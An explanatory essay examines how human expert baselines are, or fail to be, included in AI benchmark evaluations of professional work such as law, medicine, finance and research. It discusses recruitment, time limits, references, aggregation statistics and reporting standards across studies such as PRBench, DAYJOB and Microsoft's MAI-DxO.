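# Human expert baselines in evaluating AI performance on professional tasks

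## What does an expert baseline add to an AI test score?

Researchers test AI systems on professional work such as reviewing contracts, advising on patients or preparing accounts, and usually report the results as percentages. An expert baseline is the measured performance of qualified practitioners on the same tasks. Without one, readers have little to compare an AI's score with.

In an invented example, a law firm collects 40 supplier contracts that together contain 100 clauses a reviewer should flag. An AI model flags 62 of them, scoring 62%. The firm then pays practising lawyers to review the same contracts with the same instructions and reference materials, and their results change what it can conclude from the model's score. If the lawyers flag 45 on average, the model misses fewer problems than the people who do the job now, and the firm has reason to examine its own work as well as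 the software. If the lawyers also flag 62, the two are level on the count, though they may miss different clauses, and a missed liability cap can cost far more than a missed notice period. If the lawyers flag 90, the model misses 38 problems and the lawyers miss 10, so the model misses almost four times as many.

Comparing the model with last year's model would not show whether it performs as well as a lawyer, since both models could be far worse or far better than one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, also points out that human performance is a more stable reference point than the latest AI record.

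### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring what Matters* that the tasks and scoring method stand in for some broader ability. In the invented case, the contracts are the tasks, the share of clauses flagged is the scoring method, and the ability is contract review. A high score is informative only to the extent that the tasks and scoring method represent the ability well.

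Graders score a test against a reference answer, which is the answer or work product they treat as correct. Here, it is the list of 100 clauses. Whoever wrote that list may have taken a week and consulted colleagues, so it does not measure how lawyers usually perform. It can also be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) treats reference answers in medicine as estimates, in the statistical sense, of what a conscientious physician would answer.

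A memo advising a client has no single right answer, so graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the work. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a rubric-based test for law and finance. Each question has 10 to 30 true-or-false criteria, each weighted from −10 to +10. An answer fails if it doesn't meet a criterion weighted +8 or more. Negative weights mark faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An LLM judge, a large language model that grades in place of a person, decides which criteria each response meets.

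Other tests measure a harm rate, which is the share of outputs, cases or uses that graders judge harmful or potentially harmful. Readers need to know which of those units was counted. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted cases in *First, do NOHARM*. They gave AI systems real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists, and found that following the systems' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. They separated errors of commission (recommending something harmful) from errors of omission (leaving out something necessary), and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A contract reviewer can also make both kinds of error, by striking out a clause the client needs or by missing an uncapped liability.

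### Four jobs for experts

Experts can contribute to a professional test by writing the tasks, writing the reference answers or rubrics, grading the responses, or doing the tasks themselves. The test has an expert baseline only if experts do the tasks, so a test described as "built by experts" may not have one.

PRBench, for example, relied heavily on experts, but its main results include no score for lawyers or financial professionals answering the same questions. The 182 professionals who wrote its 1,100 questions and their rubrics all held law degrees or, in finance, a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. Independent experts then checked the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Experts also graded some responses by hand, which let the team compare the LLM judge with human graders. The main results rank 20 chat models, the best of which scored 0.51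 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law.

Akyürek and colleagues asked for rubrics thorough enough to cover every aspect of a perfect response, and a second expert reviewed and edited each one. A competent lawyer answering a client in the ordinary way would presumably leave out some of those points, so a score of 0.50 does not mean half of what a lawyer can do. How many points the lawyer would leave out is unknown until somebody runs the test.

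Experts' different roles in a benchmark are easy to confuse, even for people who collect baselines. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta* uses human scores from published work to place groups of people on the same scale as AI models. It lists 79.6% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts" on the finance part of PRBench, but the note beside the figure reads "Agreement between human experts". The figure measures how closely graders agreed about the models' responses, and no committee took the test. The same table lists an expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, with a note that this is the MMLU authors' estimate.

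Experts did all four jobs for GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to supply requests drawn from their own work, along with the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Other members of the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from people and models. They rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, as better than or equal to the human one. This is a real baseline because a professional did each task, but it rests on one piece of work per task, and that piece came from the same process that produced the task.

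Familiarity with the test can matter a good deal. For *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, a 2026 benchmark of planning in physical settings, ten experts who had helped develop the tasks and rubrics later each answered 120 finished questions. The paper presents the result as the performance of people who already knew the framework and warns against treating it as an independent human ceiling.

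Many tests have no human baseline of any kind. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that 52 of 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text have no human baseline.

### Three questions a comparison can answer

Once the lawyers in the invented case have done the reviews, the firm can ask whether the model matches a typical lawyer, matches the best lawyer, or meets a standard the firm set in advance, and the answers often differ.

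In 2018 the software company LawGeex tested its contract-review product against 20 experienced US lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. Senior academic lawyers supplied the reference answers. The software averaged 94% accuracy and the lawyers 85%, but the best lawyers outscored the software, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018) covered the same study under a headline that AI outperformed experienced attorneys, which was true for the average lawyer in the study but not for the best ones.

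A later study put AI slightly ahead of the best lawyer as well. LegalBenchmarks.ai set 30 contract-drafting tasks, and LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer managed 70% and the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%. The tool has a clear lead over the typical lawyer, but its lead over the best lawyer is only one reliable draft, 22 against 21, if both drafted all 30 contracts. Neither the tool nor the lawyers would satisfy a client who insists on a reliable draft nine times in ten.

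A regulator or an insurer can base a fixed standard of that sort on what clients or patients need rather than on what practitioners achieve. Practitioners may not meet that standard, in which case an AI that only matches them doesn't meet it either. Whether to use the AI anyway depends on the client's alternative, which might be an equally fallible lawyer or no lawyer.

"Typical" and "best" also need to be defined by a statistic. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest the median of the human sample as one bar and the 99th percentile as a much higher one. Their proposed sample is adults with at least a secondary education, not professionals, but the same statistics can be applied to professionals. They mention the highest score in the sample as an even stronger test, but caution that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. This is a problem in small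 studies. A sample of 20 lawyers is too small to estimate a 99th percentile, so "the best lawyer" can only mean the one who scored highest that day, which may be partly due to luck.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, observes that benchmark studies compare AI with actual human performance, while debates about replacing professionals tend to compare it with an ideal. His example is a study of 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the physicians averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211, and that some had typed a single curt line. ChatGPT's better ratings on that forum are weak evidence about how it compares with a doctor who sees the patient in person.

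### Why experts score below 100%

The practising lawyers' average of 56.7% may partly reflect bad work, but experts also lose marks for other reasons.

Some test questions have no fair answer. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a practising physician found questions that depended on missing images or units in samples from four widely used medical question sets. Another question asked for the right blade angle for a dental procedure but listed only the letters A, B, C and D as options, so even a dentist could only guess. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid questions into those with ambiguous wording, incorrect answer keys and grading problems. An expert who knows the subject can lose marks because of any of these flaws.

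Faulty reference answers can do this on a large scale. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that experts wrote for AI models. Only 668 passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain because reviewers could not settle whether they were correct. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repair.

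Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models compute medical risk scores from patient notes, and judged at least 27% of its reference answers likely to be wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. If that estimate is right, a physician who handled every case correctly would disagree with the answer key on at least 27% of them and score at most 73%. A model that scored 62% would then be at most 11 points below the physician's score, rather than 38 points below a perfect one.

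A baseline can also help when the test itself is flawed. If physicians take the same test, the flaws lower their scores too, so the gap between their scores and the model's may stay about the same even though both are too low. But flaws can also distort the gap. GPT-4 extracted the patient details behind the MedCalc-Bench answers, so a model that misreads notes the way GPT-4 did could earn credit for its mistakes, while a physician who read them correctly would lose marks.

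A time limit can also make a human baseline underestimate what experts can do. FrontierMath consists of research-grade mathematics problems that can take experts hours of joint work. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a human score of 35% on it, the share solved collectively by teams drawn from 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists in four and a half hours, with internet access. They would surely have solved more in a month, so the 35%, though a fair baseline for that session, is a poor estimate of what mathematicians can do.

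Practitioners also make mistakes. In the LawGeex study, one lawyer found only 55% of the relevant issues in one of the agreements, and another found 58%, as Legal Futures reported. The best lawyers reached 97% on one agreement. Some of the low scores may reflect honest disagreement with the academics who wrote the reference answers, but it is hard to attribute such a wide spread among experienced lawyers to that alone.

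## Which evaluations have left experts out?

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024, and about two-thirds had no human score for comparison. The share with an expert baseline is presumably smaller than the share with any human baseline, because human baselines can also come from students or paid online workers.

Some benchmarks do not need an expert baseline. One in the review tests whether a model can navigate a two-dimensional map, which is not professional work, and fewer than 10% give models complete real-world tasks. The count is also approximate, because when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their answers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

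The share is about the same in eye care, even though ophthalmologists are an obvious group of experts to test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found 187 studies up to November 2024, of which 63 (34%) compared the models with ophthalmologists at various levels of training. Those 63 can include studies that took the human answers from existing websites, where doctors may write in a hurry, as with the curt Reddit replies that Collins found.

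Missing baselines also make it hard to combine studies. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis and got an average accuracy of 59.4%, but concluded that the results varied too much for the average to be meaningful. The older GPT-3.5 even scored higher than GPT-4. Some studies may have used harder cases than others, and ophthalmologists' scores on the same cases would have helped to show which.

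### Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without experts

When AI developers release a major new model, they often publish a report describing its safety tests, some of which measure knowledge that could help a person make a chemical or biological weapon. In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six such tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but not how close it came to a working virologist's score.

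Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, redrew the chart with expert scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. This changes the interpretation considerably, because a score below expert level is a natural reason to rule out a dangerous capability, and the model was not clearly below that level on any test.

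One of the added baselines does not match the test that Gemini took. In the virology test, which covers laboratory protocols that have gone wrong, the experts had to identify every correct option, whereas Gemini had to pick a single correct one, which is much easier. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it picked one answer and 44% when SecureBio, which made the test, required all the correct ones. An earlier OpenAI model, o1, fell from 59% to 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, but experts would presumably have scored higher in the easier format too, so the chart makes Gemini look better relative to them than it should on this test.

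Google DeepMind left out a human score for the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both included one in reports published earlier that spring, so cost does not easily explain the omission. Typical practice in spring 2025 was probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose the three companies' reports for being among the most detailed of the time, and some other developers had published no report on their flagship models. Their comparison stops in June 2025, so it does not show whether developers now routinely give expert scores.

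### Benchmarks built by experts

A missing baseline is easier to overlook when experts have written the tasks and rubrics, as in PRBench, the law and finance test whose main results include no practitioner's score. Akyürek and colleagues see significant room for improvement on its "Hard" subset of 550 questions, where the best model scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. They chose the subset by taking the questions on which the models they tested scored lowest. Without lawyers' answers, we can't tell whether a given law question is routine for a tax lawyer or would defeat most of them too.

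PRBench would be one of the easier benchmarks to give an expert baseline, because its questions were designed to be answered by reasoning alone, without searches or software. Having a few dozen lawyers answer 50 questions each would be little work compared with writing the whole set.

#### The "expert-gap" in XpertBench

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, go further and report a significant "expert-gap" in current AI systems. The ByteDance team collected 1,346 tasks from practitioners and researchers. In one, the model plays a senior credit analyst comparing the orders, profit margins and cash flow of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman over two years. Most tasks have a rubric of 15 to 40 true-or-false criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 66.2% on a selection of 245 tasks.

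The main results include no expert scores, so the "expert-gap" is the difference between 66.2% and 100%, the mark for an answer that meets every criterion. The term naturally suggests that experts scored higher than the models, but a senior credit analyst might meet 90% of the criteria on the aerospace task, or 60%. In finance, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7%, which could be above or below what a typical analyst would get. The paper also calls 66% a "success rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that the model completed two-thirds of the tasks.

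The choice of tasks also lowered the scores. The team told experts to aim for tasks that models would usually fail, then kept those on which leading models did poorly. This is a sensible way to avoid a test that is too easy, but it makes the low scores poor evidence of how far models are from experts.

A first check would take little work, because every contributor also supplied a reference answer. Graders could score those answers on the same rubrics without knowing who wrote them. The marks would probably be too high, since language models drafted the rubrics with access to the reference answers and experts then revised them. Answers from a second expert who had not seen the originals would be a fairer test. Until someone runs such a comparison, *Xpertbench* supports only the narrower claim that the best models miss about a third of the weighted criteria on tasks chosen to be hard for them.

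#### Agents' Last Exam

Agents are AI systems that carry out work in many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested them on projects that professionals had already finished, often over days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks span 55 fields, and software checks most results against the professional's finished product. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, the best system in the mid-2026 results, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

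Sun and colleagues omitted an expert baseline. The finished projects prove that at least one professional could complete each task, though that person had days or weeks and each agent had at most five hours. The projects don't show how often a second professional would pass.

A second professional would probably pass some tasks. One is to run an injection-moulding simulation with specified settings and get figures within 1% of the reference, which a competent engineer with the right software should manage. But another is to choose between two competing readings of where the lung has partly collapsed in each of nine chest X-rays, with credit for matching the hidden answer. In some cases a radiologist could reasonably prefer the reading that doesn't match, and would lose marks for it.

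The lack of a baseline matters here because the benchmark was meant to compare agents with humans. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) quotes Yiyou Sun, a core author, as saying that the team built it to verify predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. A 24% pass rate is good evidence that these agents could not take over the work unaided, and professionals would very likely do better in their own fields, so the lack of a baseline matters little for now. It will matter more as agents improve, because the benchmark could not show whether an agent with a 70% pass rate had overtaken professionals.

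#### DAYJOB

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) also has no expert baseline. It tests agents on 130 assignments in healthcare and finance, each with a short request and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, and half the healthcare rubrics have 48 or more criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance.

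A strict pass rule can fail good work. A clinician who meets each criterion with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would meet all 48 criteria on a task about 23% of the time (0.97^48), slightly below the model's pass rate. Real mistakes tend to come in groups, since one wrong diagnosis can fail several criteria at once, so such a clinician would pass more often, though how much more often is unknown. The model's result also depends heavily on the rule. When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, its healthcare pass rate rose to 62.4%.

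Some of the assignments would be interesting to give to people. In one, an urgent-care clinician asks the agent to read the laboratory results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of the face. The chart also mentions neck pain and slightly slurred speech, warning signs that the clinician has missed. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis and rule out a torn artery. Testing real clinicians on the same case would show how many of them miss the signs too.

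The tax version, Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax*, appeared in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a score of 10.8% on the benchmark's 50 assignments. To pass, an attempt must meet at least 95% of the criteria. In one assignment, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, but she would lose this exemption if the sale were delayed past August 2027. Anthropic's Opus mentioned the deadline in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra mentioned it in none of its five.

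Surge AI says a tax adviser should notice such issues even if the client doesn't ask. That is a fair standard for advice, but it doesn't show how often advisers meet it. Tax experts wrote and reviewed the assignments. It is unconfirmed whether practising advisers have also attempted them, so it is too early to say they were left out.

### When leaving experts out is defensible

Cost is the obvious reason to leave experts out. The creators of the DAYJOB assignments estimate that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare assignment and 16.6 hours for a finance one. One human attempt at all 130 assignments would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and cost about $200,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Claude Opus 5.5's five attempts at every assignment cost about $6,400, based on the average costs that Finley and colleagues report.

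A baseline does not have to cover every task, however. Twenty of the healthcare assignments would take one professional about 270 hours. Larger baselines are also possible. Finley and colleagues report that professionals spent an average of 6.7 hours on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, or nearly 1,500 hours in total. Like GDPval's organisers, Sun and colleagues collected professionals' finished work, but they used it as the answer key instead of having it graded alongside the agents' work. They call human grading expensive but do not explain why they have no baseline.

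Confidentiality can be a good reason to leave experts out. A developer may not want to show questions about biological weapons to a large group of recruits. Organisers also keep tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, and each person who takes a private test could leak it. Sun and colleagues, for example, have released only about 10% of their tasks. Vetting and non-disclosure agreements reduce both risks. Confidentiality does not justify leaving experts out when the tasks are already public, as with the 50 DAYJOB healthcare assignments, which any hospital could give to its own staff.

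Some tasks are too large or varied for one person. In one part of Agents' Last Exam, an agent must build a digital skeleton for a singing character and then animate it to match a video. Studios often split that work between a rigger, who builds the skeleton, and an animator. Testing either alone would understate what professionals can do, and testing a team costs more.

Whether the omission matters depends on the claim being made. Ranking models or listing their serious errors doesn't require an expert baseline. In one DAYJOB finance task, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol checked a new client's fund reports and missed a share price entered in the wrong unit, which overstated the fund by $25.7 million. The client would be just as misinformed if half of all fund accountants missed it too. But a claim that a model is below, near or above expert level requires a score for experts. Likewise, a developer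 who wants to call a model safer than a doctor needs a safety test that reports clinicians' rate of harmful answers as well as the model's. Other researchers can sometimes add the expert score later, as happened when accountants took an accounting benchmark after its publication.

### What to report when there is no baseline

The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues, which Reed and colleagues used to assess the three model reports, covers both cases. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and five of them concern baselines. A developer with a human baseline should report:

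- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the developer obtained their performance, which would include such things as time limits and payment.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give and explain another point of comparison.

Under these rules, Google DeepMind could use the other Gemini models as its comparison, but it would still have to tell readers why it didn't include experts. The item on differences between the two tests is just as useful, because it would require anyone comparing the experts' virology scores with Gemini's to mention, as Reed and colleagues did, that the experts took the harder version.

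The standard deals with weapons-related tests, but its two requests would suit professional benchmarks equally well. Sun and colleagues could explain that their projects take days or weeks, and could have a second practitioner attempt one short task in each field. For XpertBench, the reference answers' rubric scores would be a rough comparison, as long as the authors warned that the rubrics favour those answers.

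## Who should represent the profession, and under what conditions?

The expert score in a comparison can depend heavily on which professionals the researchers choose and what help they allow. In a Microsoft study of October 2026, physicians correctly diagnosed 22% of a set of very hard cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. The AI scored 83%, a lead of 61 points over physicians without references and 47 points over those with them.

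### Generalists or specialists

Microsoft's AI was MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays five doctors who debate each case. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had already tested an earlier version. The study turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, questions a language model that holds the full case file, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis.

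The 21 physicians in the 2025 test practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

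Using generalists very likely lowered the expert score. The journal picks cases from all over medicine for their difficulty and teaching value. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist. In the simulation the doctor could only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, so knowing when to refer a patient earned no credit. Nori and colleagues accept that generalists might refer such cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists.

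Replacing the generalists with specialists would also be difficult. An oncologist would presumably do better than a family doctor on the cancers but might do worse on the infections. Assigning each case to the right specialist would reveal part of the answer, since a haematologist given a case can guess that the problem is in the blood. A better design would let a generalist consult specialists or hand the case over, and would score the diagnosis they reached together, but it would need many more physicians.

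The October 2026 study, published in *Science* and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), improved the conditions but kept the same kind of physician. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes them as general physicians. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists or general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or to several doctors working together. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft did not test specialist teams.

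The study also included more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Generalists are a more reasonable comparison here, and the AI's lead was smaller, at 33 percentage points. But an internist or general practitioner may do worse on these cases than a doctor who works in an emergency department every day.

Whether generalists are the right comparison depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. In a remote clinic with one family doctor and no specialist nearby, the 83% and 36% are the relevant figures, at least for simulated cases, and they suggest that the system could name many diseases the doctor would miss. A large hospital can call on specialists, and we don't know how they would have done on the same cases. The study therefore supports only the claim that the AI beats individual generalists on very hard cases.

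### Years of practice and recruitment

Experts usually score higher with more experience, but mainly in the field where they gained it. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an AI agent called MIRA with two groups of physicians on cases from hospital records. The first group consisted of four board-certified physicians from one university hospital in Germany, who had practised for 7 to 11 years. The second consisted of four residents, a radiologist with 12 years' experience and a blood-cancer specialist with 15. One of the residents had only just passed the licensing exam.

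The two most experienced physicians were in the mixed group, and neither was a generalist. A radiologist with 12 years' experience reads scans very well but may not have chosen a patient's first medicines for a long time. An average of all ten physicians would be hard to interpret because it would not represent either experienced or new ward doctors. Separate results for each group are more useful because a hospital can look at the doctors most like its own.

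Recruitment also affects the score. Recruiting from famous employers will probably produce a higher score than randomly sampling the profession, and an open call with little screening may produce a lower one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took the first approach in *TasteVal*, which measures how well AI models design experiments in AI research and interpret the results. They recruited 24 researchers who had experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

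That choice suits their purpose, which is to forecast how quickly AI could speed up research at leading laboratories, because AI would have to match people from those laboratories. It would not suit a study of how a typical machine-learning engineer performs. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, since a busy specialist has less time for a study than someone between jobs, but it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the score.

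### How many people, and whose score counts

Testing more people makes an average more reliable but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. An average from very few people can be almost useless. In *AgentClinic*, a test in which a model plays a doctor and questions a simulated patient, the human score of 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, came from three physicians. That range, 25.5% to 82.5%, includes the scores of eight of the 11 models tested. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.1%, but three physicians are too few to show whether it was better than doctors in general.

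The organisers also have to turn several people's results into one number. Suppose five accountants prepare the same set of accounts and score 10, 62, 66, 70 and 92 out of 100. The one who scored 10 misread the instructions. An AI model scores 64.

| Expert baseline | Score | Result for the AI (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 4 points ahead |
| Median | 66 | 2 points behind |
| Best attempt | 92 | 28 points behind |

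The AI beats the mean only because one accountant did so badly. Three of the five accountants did about as well as the AI or better, and a fourth, who scored 62, was only slightly behind. The median is less sensitive to a single failure, so it is a better guide to the typical accountant. The mean can still be the right choice for a client who bears the consequences of the failures, since one set of accounts in five was that bad.

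A different problem with using the best attempt is that its score rises with the number of people tested. If the organisers had picked two of these five accountants at random, the better one would have scored 77 on average. The best of three would have averaged 83, and the best of all five scored 92. The same AI, scoring 80, would usually look superhuman in a study with two experts and below expert level in a study with five.

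Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert result on each of their eight tasks as the baseline. At least two experts tried each task, with an average of three. They compared how much computing time the model and the best expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

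This comparison is demanding for the AI because the human result is the best of two or more attempts, whereas a model's multiplier is an average over about six runs on each task. A comparison with the median expert would probably have put Opus 5.5 further ahead, and might have changed the verdict on the older Opus 4.8, whose multiplier was 0.84. But the best of three people is still far from the best researcher in the field, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 designs experiments better than every human researcher.

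### Pay and time

Pay can raise or lower the expert score, because a fixed fee per case gives experts a reason to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work. Jaffe and Sherburn put the experts' salary at $119 an hour. They also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting the task. The experts knew only roughly what the problem would be, so they could refresh their knowledge without solving it early.

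Letting experts read up on a subject before the test makes the baseline stronger and is probably fair. A language model was trained on a large part of the research literature, while a researcher who last worked on the subject two years ago may have forgotten the details. In ordinary work, the researcher would review them first.

More time should also improve experts' scores, at least until they run out of ideas or patience. Nori and colleagues set no time limit on the physicians but asked them to finish as many cases as possible. The physicians completed an average of 36 cases each and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours in all. Some may have given a diagnosis sooner than they would have with a single puzzling patient, so the request probably lowered their score, though nobody knows by how much.

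It is hard to give people and AI equal working time. TasteVal gave both 40 hours of use of one graphics processor within a 120-hour limit. An AI agent can work for all 120 hours, five days and nights. If the experts' clock also ran overnight, they had to sleep for part of that time, although they could leave a long experiment running.

The experts and models had equal computing time, but an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models could do considerably better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts. A research manager with a fixed budget would want to see a comparison at equal cost, while one who is short of graphics processors would care more about their comparison at equal computing time.

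### Reference materials

Access to references raises the expert score. Nori and colleagues told physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical information. They had good reason, since the journal's cases are online and a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. But doctors look things up at work, which is one reason Nori and colleagues describe their physician score as only a first approximation.

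In the 2026 study, physicians with references scored 36%, compared with 22% for those without. The 14-point difference is only a rough measure of how much the earlier restriction mattered, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Few of the physicians with references can have found the published answers through them, or their score would have been much higher.

The restriction greatly affects how impressive the AI looks. The 2025 paper reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. In 2026 the ratio was 3.7 for physicians without references but 2.3 for physicians with them, as 박 reports, and 1.7 on the emergency cases. All these ratios are correct, but 2.3 is the fairest for the very hard cases, because a doctor who can't identify a disease will normally look it up.

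People and AI should also get the same information about the task. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four TasteVal tasks, in which the model was not told how the organisers would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had done the original versions, which explained the scoring, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

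### AI tools

Letting experts use AI will often raise their scores, but the scores then measure the person and the AI together. Nori and colleagues banned language models because they wanted to measure what physicians could do on their own. They also noted that some search engines now show AI-written summaries, which might contain the diagnosis. Researchers who want an unaided baseline but allow web searches have to block those summaries, or at least record who used them.

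In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, each expert decided without AI help which experiments to run and what the results meant, while an AI agent called the Coder wrote and ran the programs. The models under test worked with the same Coder, which wasn't told whether a person or a model was giving the instructions. Slow programming therefore wouldn't put an expert with good ideas at a disadvantage.

A baseline of researchers working without AI works well for measuring judgement about experiments. It is less useful for deciding whether to replace a researcher, because many researchers now discuss their plans and results with an AI model. A company making that decision would also want a separate comparison with researchers who have that help.

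### Practice with the format

Experts can lose points because an evaluation's format is unfamiliar. The physicians in the 2025 study typed their questions into a chat window and had to name each medical test exactly, requesting a "complete blood count," for example, rather than "blood work." Experienced doctors are used to examining patients and talking to nurses, so they may need several cases to adjust. The physicians also didn't learn whether their diagnoses were correct, which kept the evaluation controlled but gave them little chance to improve.

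A few unscored practice cases would reduce this problem. They should resemble the real cases only in format. Experts who have seen the rubric or helped write the tasks have a different advantage, as did the ten experts in the planning benchmark who already knew its framework.

TasteVal's format was unusual too, because researchers normally write or at least read the code for their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether having to give instructions to a separate Coder held back an AI model. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, so the separation made no clear difference. This result may not hold for people, who might notice a mistake in their own code that they would miss in someone else's report.

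### Familiarity with the client or project

Someone who already knows the client or project works faster and usually better. An accountant who has kept a company's books for six years knows that one customer always pays late and that an odd-looking transfer in March is the owner's pension contribution. A freelancer opening the same books for the first time has to find this out, as does an AI model given only the files.

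The effect can be very large in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR combined the times of the people who succeeded, then estimated each AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it could complete half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing tasks that take those people an hour.

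In a small experiment on METR's own software, skilled outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. The contractors had to learn how the software worked before they could change it.

A slow baseline therefore makes the AI look better when tasks are measured by how long they take people. If METR timed contractors on this repair, it would credit a model that could make it with an hour's work. The model would save the maintainer only a few minutes, and explaining the problem and checking the result might take longer than that. Kwa and colleagues accordingly suggest that their time horizons are closer to the time needed by someone new to a project than by someone who knows it well.

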